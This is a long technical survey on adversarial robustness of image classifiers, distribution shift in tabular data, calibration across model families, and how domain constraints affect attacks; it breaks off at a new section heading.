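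Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights. They trained both on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The networks had almost the same clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, with 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S.

With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an L-infinity budget of 0.001, the transformer kept 22.1% accuracy and the convolutional network 17.8%. But 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file, which has 255 steps. At the more usual budget of 4/255, both networks fell to 0%. A useful comparison at that budget requires networks that are already somewhat robust, and adversarial training is the standard way to produce them.

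### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss *L* measures how bad an answer is. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small after an attacker has made it as large as the budget ε allows:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

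The maximum inside the brackets is over changes **δ** to one image. The minimum outside is over the weights, which have to serve all the images. In practice, the training program alternates between the two problems for each batch of images:

1. Add a small random change to each image, within the budget.
2. Run a gradient attack for several steps, each of which moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss and pulls back any pixel that has gone past the budget.
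3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed images, then go on to the next batch.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten attack steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 in either direction, enough to move a pixel from one limit to the other. They estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The search may also miss the change that most increases the loss, so the trained network is not guaranteed to withstand a better attack.

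Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy too. Suppose a hundred pixels are each 0.02 brighter, on average, in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs. Each pixel is a weak clue, but together they could identify the animal quite well. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker can darken all of these pixels in a photograph of a cat by more than that difference, so that they suggest a dog. The network does better under attack if it ignores these pixels, but then it can't use them to classify unaltered photographs either.

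Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, estimated this loss of accuracy for the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, by comparing each model's clean accuracy with that of an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, and 8.5 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, it was 17.5 points, or 14.0 for exact architecture matches only. Many of the robust models had extra training images that the ordinary ones lacked, so the averages may understate how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy.

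Transformers show a similar drop in accuracy on unaltered images when trained adversarially. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the largest transformer reached 82.65% accuracy on ImageNet with ordinary training. RobustBench lists the adversarially trained version at 73.76%.

### Transformers and convolutional networks under equal training

Bai and colleagues next trained their two networks adversarially, with a budget of 4/255 and a one-step attack. At first the transformer, DeiT-S, was much more robust than ResNet-50. The difference depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function in each unit. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so has a sharp corner at zero. DeiT-S uses GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. Switching ResNet-50 to GELU removed the gap.

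| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 4/255) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 35.50% |

This result shows that the transformer's advantage didn't come from self-attention. It doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant, because an activation function is arguably part of the architecture. The transformer was also sensitive to how it was trained. With heavy augmentation from the start, adversarial training almost failed, and DeiT-S kept only about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack. When the augmentation increased gradually over the first ten epochs, DeiT-S kept about 44%.

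Attacks that paste small textured patches onto an image gave a similar result. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S had 47.7% accuracy under such an attack and ResNet-50 had 19.7%. But the standard training of DeiT-S includes CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another. When ResNet-50 was trained with CutMix and a second augmentation, its accuracy under attack was 52.4%.

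Under natural shift, by contrast, DeiT-S did better than ResNet-50, scoring 12.2% against 3.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult real photographs. The best training that Bai and colleagues found for ResNet-50 raised its score only to 6.3%, and training it to imitate DeiT-S didn't close the gap either. They concluded that self-attention itself helps with unfamiliar images. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) disputes this. Whatever the cause, the model that did better under natural shift did not necessarily do better under deliberate attack.

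### How the training recipe changes the ranking

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) repeated the comparison with newer networks and changed the training one step at a time. They used ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, and ViT, the standard vision transformer. They also replaced the first layer of each, which normally cuts the image into separate patches, with a few small convolutional layers called a ConvStem. The table gives robust accuracy at 4/255 for the small versions of both networks with a ConvStem. Each row adds one change to the training used in the row above.

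| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random starting weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinarily trained network | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Add heavy augmentation | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| Train for 300 epochs | 49.5% | 48.1% |

ConvNeXt, the convolutional network, is ahead of ViT, the transformer, in the first and third rows but behind in the second. The second row alone would suggest that transformers are more robust. Over the whole recipe, ConvNeXt gained 11.9 points and ViT gained 13.7, compared with a final difference of 1.4 points between them.

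The choice of architecture mattered more for attacks that the training hadn't covered. Singh and colleagues trained the networks only against L-infinity changes but also tested them against L2 changes with a budget of 2. Adding the ConvStem to the fully trained ConvNeXt-T raised its accuracy by less than one point under L-infinity attack, from 48.6% to 49.5%, but by about ten points under L2 attack, from 38.0% to 48.4%. They don't know why the gain was larger under L2 attack.

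Among larger networks of nearly equal size, ConvNeXt-B had 56.1% accuracy under L-infinity attack and ViT-B had 54.7%. Under L2 attack ViT-B did better, with 56.3% against 49.1% for ConvNeXt-B. Singh and colleagues found no clear winner. *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) found that transformers are often more robust to several kinds of attack, while convolutional networks tend to overfit to particular ones. The effect of the ConvStem suggests that a small change to a convolutional network can remove much of this weakness.

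### The RobustBench standings

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy that RobustBench listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, achieved by Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16, a convolutional network with 94 layers and 16 times the base width. The model's clean accuracy is 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

Bunzel ranks another model, MeanSparse, first, with a score of 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the model's unusual design lowers the score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks models by the lowest figure anyone has found.

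*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, listed a best robust accuracy of 59.68% for ImageNet at 4/255 on its software page in May 2026. The model, Swin-L, is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, and its clean accuracy is 78.62%. The two records aren't directly comparable, because the ImageNet budget is half as large and the task has a hundred times as many classes.

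Differences in training may explain much of the lead that convolutional networks hold over transformers on small images. On CIFAR-10, the best pure transformer, XCiT-L12, reaches 57.58%, about 16 points below the record. The record model trained on 300 million synthetic images, while RobustBench lists none for the transformer. In a fairer comparison, Singh and colleagues took a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, that they had trained adversarially on ImageNet, retrained it on CIFAR-10, and got 58.17%, within a point of the transformer.

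The transformers' lead on ImageNet is also small. In one study, a Swin-L scored 59.56% and a ConvNeXt-L scored 58.48%. The study's two networks at the next size down were 0.34 points apart.

### Where does more scale lead?

Larger networks are more robust if they are trained adversarially. In the 50-epoch runs by Singh and colleagues, robust accuracy rose from 47.5% to 54.4% as ConvNeXt grew from 29 million to 89 million weights, and from 44.0% to 52.6% as ViT grew from 23 million to 87 million.

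Model size has less effect when training data are scarce. One method on RobustBench, trained on CIFAR-10 without extra images, reached 56.26% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-34-10 and 57.61% with the much larger WideResNet-70-16.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how size and data work together. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

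$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'.$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but *E′* does not. *B′* and *E′* depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available at the time. The record model needed a little over 10²¹ operations. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates over nearly nine orders of magnitude and assumes the same kind of network and training throughout. It is good evidence that scaling up this method is impractical, but weaker evidence for exactly where accuracy levels off.

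People don't reach 100% either. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network and estimated human accuracy at about 90%. In roughly one image in ten, the original label no longer fit the picture, but the corrupted-instance definition of adversarial risk still counts any other answer as a failure. The study was small, but it implies that a model would have to mislabel some images to score 100% on this benchmark.

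### Are larger language models more robust?

Language models need a separate test because pixel budgets such as 4/255 have no direct equivalent in text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked several families of language model on classification tasks such as spam detection. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

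Adversarial training changed the effect of model size. Larger models gained more robustness from each adversarial example than smaller models did, but each example took more computing power to process. Overall, the larger models needed more computing power for the same gain.

Attackers can use more computing power too. For every model that Howe and colleagues studied, extra computation helped the attacker more than extra adversarial training helped the defender. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so the researchers suggest that defenders might gain the advantage in the long run. They are extrapolating from classification tasks. Current chat assistants produce open-ended text and have had several kinds of safety training, so the same trend may not hold for them.

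### What the objective, data and architecture contribute

RobustBench has enough CIFAR-10 entries to compare these factors roughly one at a time. The training objective makes the largest difference. An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. An early adversarially trained network of similar design, a WideResNet-34-10 from 2018, has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. By 2022, better training procedures had raised the robust accuracy of that architecture to 57.81% without extra images.

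Data come next. The table follows one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, through four entries.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 only | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| With 1 million synthetic images | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| With 100 million synthetic images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| With 50 million images from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The entries come from different papers, so other changes in training could explain some of the gain. But independent entries with the same architecture and a similar amount of data agree closely, at 57.61% without synthetic images and 63.35% with one million. More data also recovered most of the lost clean accuracy. An 18-layer network with 100 million synthetic images reaches 58.50%, slightly more than the 70-layer network without them.

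Redesigning the network has added less at the top of the leaderboard. Peng and colleagues modified the WideResNet architecture in *Robust Principles* (2023) and raised the record from 70.69% to 71.07%, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. The previous and new record holders both used 50 million synthetic images. The larger effects of architecture came from details such as a smooth activation function or a ConvStem, which both convolutional networks and transformers can use. These comparisons therefore give little reason to choose between convolution and attention for robustness to attack before choosing the training objective and data.

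The training objective also determines which changes a network learns to withstand. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained against L-infinity changes (at most 8/255 per pixel) classified 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1% correctly. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole image, and training against such small changes does not prepare a network for that. Fog is an unfavourable case, however, because adversarial training helps on average across the full set of simulated corruptions.

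## Which model families stay accurate when the data change, and which report trustworthy confidence?

Some changes in the data, such as fog in a photograph, alter the input but leave the correct answer the same. Others alter how common each answer is, or which answer is correct for a given input. For some of these changes, the model family has little effect on how much accuracy drops.

### Three ways the data can change

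Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, call a change in the inputs covariate shift and a change in how common each label is label shift. In a third kind, concept shift, the chance of each label for a given input changes. Real shifts almost always mix all three in unknown proportions.

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients have a certain infection, but records only whether each one has a fever. Among its first 100 patients, the best rule is to predict infection for everyone with a fever. The table shows how well this rule works on 100 later patients after each kind of shift.

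| Situation | Infected, with fever | Infected, without fever | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training data | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% |
| Covariate shift: more patients have a fever | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% |
| Label shift: the infection becomes rarer | 8 of 26 | 2 of 74 | 80% |
| Concept shift: a new variant rarely causes fever | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 20% |

The covariate shift does no harm here. The label shift leaves the accuracy at 80% but makes the predicted probabilities wrong. A model fitted to the training data predicts an 80% risk of infection for every patient with a fever, but the true risk is now 8 in 26, or 31%.

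With a single yes-or-no input, a linear model, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a tree and a neural network all learn the same rule, so the concept shift reduces the accuracy of every model family to 20%. The clinic can't detect the problem from unlabelled records because half its patients still have a fever. It needs new labels, or another input that identifies the variant.

Covariate shift can be more harmful when a model has many inputs, because the new data may then contain combinations of values that were rare or absent in training. Model families differ in how they handle such cases.

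### Trees and neural networks on shifted tables

TableShift is a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a shift between the training data and a second test set. One task, for example, tests a model that predicts students' answers on schools that were absent from the training data. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, including boosted trees, neural networks for tables and methods designed to withstand shift. They tuned each method on data from before the shift.

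The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the shift for two boosted-tree programs (CatBoost and XGBoost), a plain neural network and a transformer for tabular data.

| Task | What differs | CatBoost | XGBoost | Plain network | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Food stamps | Region | 84.9 → 82.5 | 84.4 → 82.0 | 84.1 → 81.5 | 84.3 → 81.6 |
| Diabetes | Race | 87.7 → 83.3 | 87.7 → 83.2 | 87.7 → 83.2 | 87.7 → 83.2 |
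| College completion | Type of institution | 95.7 → 88.5 | 94.2 → 83.0 | 94.7 → 84.5 | 94.8 → 85.9 |
| Students' answers | School | 94.3 → 58.4 | 93.0 → 59.1 | 93.3 → 58.3 | 93.9 → 59.2 |
| Home-equity loans (HELOC) | Estimated risk level | 72.7 → 58.2 | 74.5 → 43.1 | 73.4 → 53.8 | 74.5 → 43.1 |

On the first four tasks, each model's accuracy falls by more than the gap between the best and worst models after the shift. On the diabetes data, accuracy falls by about 4.5 points, and the models finish within 0.1 points of each other. On the college data, where the final gap is much larger, the best and worst models are both boosted trees, and the two neural networks fall between them.

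HELOC appears to be an exception, but its figures may have little to do with model families. Eight of the methods all have 74.5% accuracy before the shift and 43.1% after it, probably because they gave every applicant the same answer. A constant answer would lose exactly those 31.4 points, because the share of applicants who repay differs by that much between the two test sets.

Accuracy also can't separate the models on the childhood lead task, which predicts whether a child has a high level of lead in the blood. High levels are so rare that a model can score well by giving every child the same answer. All 12 methods tested have an accuracy of 97.1% before the shift and 92.0% after it.

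No method consistently outperformed the boosted trees. This is fairly strong evidence for the trees, because Gardner and colleagues included a task only if tuned tree models performed differently after the shift, and where several splits of the data were plausible, they chose the one that hurt the trees most. The methods designed to withstand shift narrowed the gap between accuracy before and after the shift, but mainly by lowering accuracy before it.

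### Tabular foundation models

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of these models on three TableShift tasks: HELOC, childhood lead and voting. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A model that always gives the same answer gets 0.5, although its accuracy can be high when one class is much more common than the other.

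After the shift, ROC-AUC fell by amounts ranging from 0.003 on the voting data to 0.060 on the childhood lead data. On HELOC, the models scored between 0.70 and 0.74 before the shift, and Mitra lost the most. The two versions of TabICL had only moderate scores before the shift but the highest scores after it.

These losses can't be compared directly with the larger falls in accuracy on HELOC, because they are measured in ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC compares positive cases with negative ones, so a change in class frequencies alone can affect accuracy but not ROC-AUC. The study also included no tree models, so it can't show whether foundation models withstand shift better than trees do. Its comparison of models pre-trained on real and synthetic tables is hard to use because the study puts TabFM in the real-data group but elsewhere describes TabFM's training data as synthetic.

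*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, October 2026) directly compares model families when some groups are scarce in the training data. It defines groups by combining a two-valued attribute with the correct label, which gives four groups per attribute. Mean group accuracy is the average of the four groups' accuracies, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of them. The table also includes a test on census data in which models trained on one state predicted income in that state and then in a different one.

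| Model | Five datasets, mean group | Five datasets, worst group | Income, same state, mean group | Income, other state, mean group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain neural network | 72.14% | 44.67% | 77.90% | 77.17% |
| XGBoost | 72.88% | 46.03% | 79.13% | 78.15% |
| CatBoost | 72.75% | 45.95% | 78.86% | 77.98% |
| TabICL | 73.56% | 47.52% | 79.62% | 78.25% |

TabICL, the foundation model, leads slightly in every column. On the five datasets, the four models score within three points of each other on the worst group, and each scores 26 to 27 points lower on that group than on average. The income test had a milder shift, between Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Moving to another state lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.4 points, which is about the same as the gap between the models. The choice of model family therefore matters about as much as a mild shift and much less than a severe one.

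Changing the training objective had a far larger effect. Kim and colleagues grouped the training rows by how similar they were in the internal representation of TabPFN-3, another foundation model. They then adjusted 0.016% of the model's weights to reduce the loss on whichever group had the highest loss. Average worst-group accuracy on the five datasets rose from 47.94% to 72.57%.

The adjusted weights control how much each context row counts towards a prediction. In a simulation where two minority groups made up 10% of the training rows, a typical new row from a minority group drew 23% of its prediction from rows of its own group before the adjustment and 56% after it. Some of the improvement on the real datasets may come from predicting the rarer label more often, because the groups are defined partly by label. On the income data transferred between states, the gain was only about four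 points.

### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of many models before and after a shift in the data. When each model's accuracy after the shift is plotted against its accuracy before, the points often lie close to a straight line. Where they do, a model family does better after the shift only because it did better before.

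For example, suppose the line shows that models with 80% accuracy on the original data fall to 60% on the changed data, and models with 90% fall to 75%. A model with 86% should then fall to 69%. If it falls only to 74%, researchers call the extra five percentage points its effective robustness.

In TableShift, Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy before and after the shift. This figure pools all the tasks, so part of the correlation may only reflect that easy tasks tend to stay easy. Accuracy before the shift and the change in class frequencies together explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy after it, so model family could explain very little more.

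The line can disappear under concept shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), introduced WhyShift, a benchmark based on census and traffic data. They trained 22 methods with 200 settings each and tested them in other places or years. They estimated how much of each drop in performance came from concept shift by comparing errors on the kinds of case found in both the training data and the new data. If a model does worse on these shared cases, the relation between input and label must have changed.

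Concept shift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, was the main cause in at least 80% of the 169 pairs of places or years where accuracy fell by more than eight points. When a model of Californian incomes was used in Puerto Rico, concept shift accounted for 89% of the loss. Models' accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation in their accuracy in Puerto Rico. The figure was 4% for traffic accidents in California and Oregon, but 84% in a simulated shift from younger to older Californians, which changed only the inputs.

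Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in tables because tables leave out relevant facts, whereas a photograph usually contains most of what is needed to label it. They tested this by adding each person's English proficiency to the income data. XGBoost's loss of accuracy when moved from California to Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding it gave no significant improvement in South Dakota, so which input is missing depends on where the model is used.

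Tree ensembles were competitive in six of the seven WhyShift settings that Liu and colleagues studied most closely, but they lost about as much accuracy as the other methods when the data shifted. Their good results after the shift may just reflect a better fit before it. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) extended the comparison to 45 methods and found that those built to withstand shift did no better than ordinary ones. Among the robust methods, the underlying model class and the tuning mattered more than the size or type of shift they were set to guard against.

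### How to measure calibration

A model that loses accuracy after a shift is less dangerous if its confidence falls too. The usual measure of whether confidence matches accuracy is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, sort *n* predictions into bins of similar confidence. For each bin *b*, compare the share of correct answers, acc(*b*), with the average confidence, conf(*b*). Then average the differences, weighted by the number of predictions *n*<sub>b</sub> in each bin:

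$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|.$$

Suppose a model makes ten predictions, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.6. Four in each bin are correct. The model is overconfident by 0.1 in the first bin and underconfident by 0.2 in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The model's average confidence (0.75) is only 0.05 below its accuracy (0.8) because the two errors partly cancel. They don't cancel in the ECE because it uses the absolute value of each bin's error.

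Ten predictions are far too few to test calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gives five answers at 0.9 confidence would still get at least one wrong 41% of the time.

### How calibration differs between families

In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that different model families distort probabilities in different ways. Boosted trees and support vector machines gave probabilities too close to 0.5. Among cases scored at 0.8, for example, clearly more than 80% would be positive. Neural networks and bagged trees (ensembles that average trees grown on random samples of the data) were well calibrated.

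The distortion was easily corrected by fitting a curve on separate data to convert scores into probabilities. Boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines then gave the best probabilities of all the methods. These results don't transfer directly to current tree programs, because the boosting method of 2005 wasn't designed to give accurate probabilities, whereas XGBoost normally minimises a loss that penalises inaccurate ones.

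Neural networks lost their reputation for good calibration when *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that the larger networks of the time were badly overconfident. A 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 16.5% on CIFAR-100. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident, but this extra confidence isn't justified on new images.

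Guo and colleagues found that a simple correction called temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to about 1.3%. Temperature scaling divides all the network's scores by one number, the temperature, chosen on separate data. If two classes have scores of 4 and 2, the network's confidence in the first is 88%. With a temperature of 2, the scores become 2 and 1, and the confidence falls to 73%. Dividing doesn't change the order of the scores, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same.

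Newer image networks were better calibrated even without this correction. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the best-calibrated models included recent designs without convolutions, such as vision transformers. The calibration of these designs also deteriorated less under distribution shift. Model size and the amount of pre-training didn't fully explain the difference, so the researchers concluded that architecture is a major factor in calibration.

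Later training can make a well-calibrated model less so. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, but much less so after the further training that prepared it for use as an assistant. So knowing a current model's family, such as transformer, is not enough to predict whether its confidence is reliable.

### What happens far from the training data

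ECE measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy on a test set. It gives no information about inputs unlike any in that set, where the model's confidence depends largely on how it is built.

A decision tree's output stays constant beyond its outermost thresholds. If the highest income threshold in a credit model is 80,000, the model treats incomes of 100,000 and 10 billion alike. It reports the same confidence for both, so the output doesn't reveal that the second value is absurd. The same holds for an ensemble of trees.

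A logistic regression becomes more confident as a point moves away from the decision boundary. The linear model used earlier to calculate distances has the score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.2. At (0.5, 0.5) the score is 0.3, which gives a probability of 57%. At (5, 5) the score is 4.8 and the probability is 99.2%, even if no training example was near that point.

*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. Far enough along a straight path, each ReLU unit either stays at zero or changes linearly, so the whole network becomes linear. The gap between its highest score and the others then usually grows in proportion to the distance. Temperature scaling divides this gap by a fixed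 number, which delays the effect but can't prevent it. The proof matters most for inputs without natural limits. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't move arbitrarily far from the training data.

A Gaussian process can become more uncertain as inputs move away from its training data. It starts with a prior, an assumed average and variance for the output before any data, and updates it according to how similar a new input is to the training examples. With a common similarity function, exp(−*d*²/2) for an example at distance *d*, the similarity is 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 3. If the prior variance is 1 and there is one noise-free training example, the variance of the prediction is 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.9999 at distance 3. Far from the data, the model is almost as uncertain as it was before it saw any. This requires a similarity function that falls toward zero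 with distance, which not every Gaussian process has.

Tabular foundation models don't have this safeguard automatically. As Kim and colleagues describe it, TabPFN-3 gives each context row a weight and adds up the weights of the rows with each label to get the class probabilities. The weights always add up to one, however unusual the new row is. If most of the weight falls on rows with the same label, the model will be confident even when none of them is a good match. A *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier has the same weakness, since five distant neighbours can still agree unanimously. (How the number of inputs affects the detection of unfamiliar cases is a separate question.)

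### Does improving one property improve the others?

In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) measured ordinary accuracy, robustness to distribution shift, robustness to attack, calibration and out-of-distribution detection in more than 500 image models. The tasks were to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, land use in satellite images, and cancer in microscope images of tissue from different hospitals.

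They scored robustness as the share of ordinary accuracy that a model kept, so that a model didn't count as robust merely for being accurate. Before comparing the properties, they subtracted the average score of each group of training methods, because a method that raises two scores would otherwise make the two properties look connected.

Most pairs of properties were almost unrelated, with one explaining less than 20% of the variation in the other. The clearest exception was that better-calibrated models tended to be more robust to distribution shift, with one property explaining 20% to 32% of the variation in the other across the three tasks. Ordinary accuracy was weakly negatively correlated with robustness to attack.

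Accuracy after a shift had a roughly linear relationship with accuracy before it for the animal and satellite images, but not for the cancer images. The same was true of calibration. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model whose confidence figures are reliable on the hospital's own images will have reliable ones elsewhere.

Temperature scaling generally improved calibration but had no strong effect on robustness to attack or out-of-distribution detection. Only adversarial training consistently produced high robustness to attack. Starting from a pre-trained network improved several properties at once, especially robustness to shifts in the data, and ensembles also improved most of them. All the models were neural networks for images, so these results may not hold for tree-based models or tabular data.

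CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University that funded the project, published a summary for policymakers. CSET warns that a system that is reliable in one sense may not be in another, and that improving the measured properties may leave unmeasured ones unchanged. It therefore advises against a single technical test of reliability and recommends choosing the properties that matter for each use.

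The summary overstates the separation in one case. It says that data augmentation did not clearly improve calibration, but Corso and colleagues found that their best models with augmentation improved more in calibration than in any other property. The warning still fits the results. For example, the pre-trained networks gained less overall on the cancer images than on the other tasks, mainly because they had little robustness to attack.

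## Why is an algorithm more dependable in one domain than in another?

In Corso and colleagues' tests, pre-training helped less with cancer images than with animal photographs or satellite images, so a method's success in one domain is weak evidence that it will work in another. Dependability varies between domains partly because they differ in which changes to an input are possible, how far apart the classes lie, how much the data vary from place to place, whether the model's answers affect its later inputs, and how long the task takes.

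### Which changes to an input are possible?

An attacker can change any pixel of a photograph independently of the others, and the result is still an image. Many other kinds of data must follow rules, known as domain constraints. In a record of network traffic, for example, only connections that use the TCP protocol can have TCP flags, the markers that open and close such a connection. A record that combines TCP flags with another protocol can't describe real traffic, so a monitoring system can discard it. An attacker who changes malware must keep the program working.

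In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) measured how much such rules hinder an attacker. They used about 148,000 records of network connections, with 11 inputs each, and 10,000 web pages, with 10 inputs each. Half of the web pages were phishing pages. Before any attack, their models correctly classified about 70% of the connections and over 94% of the web pages.

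The researchers learned the rules from the data by starting with every possible rule of a given form and deleting each one that a real record broke. Suppose the records have two yes-or-no inputs, A and B, that always match. A record with two noes eliminates the rule "at least one is yes", and a record with two yeses eliminates "at least one is no". The remaining rules require A and B to match. On the real data, the procedure left 5,330 rules for the connections and 1,995 for the web pages. A rule learned this way may forbid a rare but valid combination that the data lacked. To limit this risk, they used the most permissive set of rules that their method could learn.

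A standard gradient attack didn't account for the rules, and up to 82% of the records it altered broke at least one. The researchers then used a solver to try to repair these records by changing up to a fifth of their inputs. On the phishing data, enforcing the rules restored as much as 34% of the model's accuracy. Part of this gain came from counting records that the solver couldn't repair as correctly classified. These made up about 40% of the records from the gradient attack.

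Rules protect much less against an attacker who plans for them. Sheatsley and colleagues designed an attack that changes one input at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its records broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for the gradient attack, and the solver could repair almost all of them. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and Papernot, 2020) had already concluded that constraints don't appear to make a domain robust. An attacker who could change only five randomly chosen inputs could still produce adversarial examples. The two studies are compatible, since rules can make successful attacks rarer without preventing them.

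*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested more domains with an attack that, like the stronger one in Djilani and colleagues' study, looks for small changes that fool the model and obey the domain's rules. For example, a web address's host name can't be longer than the whole address, and an attacker can't reduce the number of connections in network traffic.

The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among five neural networks with ordinary training.

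| Data | Inputs | Rules | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Credit | 28 | 9 | 66.4–69.5% | 0.0–53.6% |
| Web addresses | 63 | 14 | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9–58.0% |
| Intensive care | 186 | 31 | 72.3–79.8% | 5.3–60.9% |
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 360 | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% |
| Malware | 24,222 | 7 | 93.0–99.0% | 93.0–97.0% |

The number of rules doesn't predict how much accuracy a network keeps. Every network kept at least 93% accuracy on the malware data, which have only seven rules, but one network, TabNet, fell from 96% to 0% on the botnet data, which have 360. What the rules cover may matter more than their number, because each malware rule involves most of the 24,222 inputs, so changing one value can require changing many others.

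The attack budget could also explain the malware result. Simonetto and colleagues limited the L2 length of a change to 0.5 in every domain. A change of that length, spread evenly, alters each of 28 inputs by about 0.09 but each of 24,222 inputs by only about 0.003. The experiment can't separate the effect of this limit from that of the rules. Still, the models trained on the dataset with by far the most inputs were the least fragile, so a large number of inputs doesn't always make a model easy to fool.

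Rules can also make a model look more robust than it is. Simonetto and colleagues count an attack as a failure if the altered record breaks a rule, so an attack that ignores the rules often fails even when a valid change would have fooled the model. Among networks with ordinary training, they found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignored the rules and robustness to those that obeyed them. A bank that chose a credit model by testing it with attacks that ignore the rules could easily choose a fragile one.

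The same defence can also have opposite effects in two domains. Adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of STG, one of the five networks, from 58.0% to 90.0% on web addresses. On the credit data, it lowered STG's robust accuracy from 53.6% to 12.1% and its accuracy without an attack from 66.4% to 15.6%.

### How far apart are the classes?

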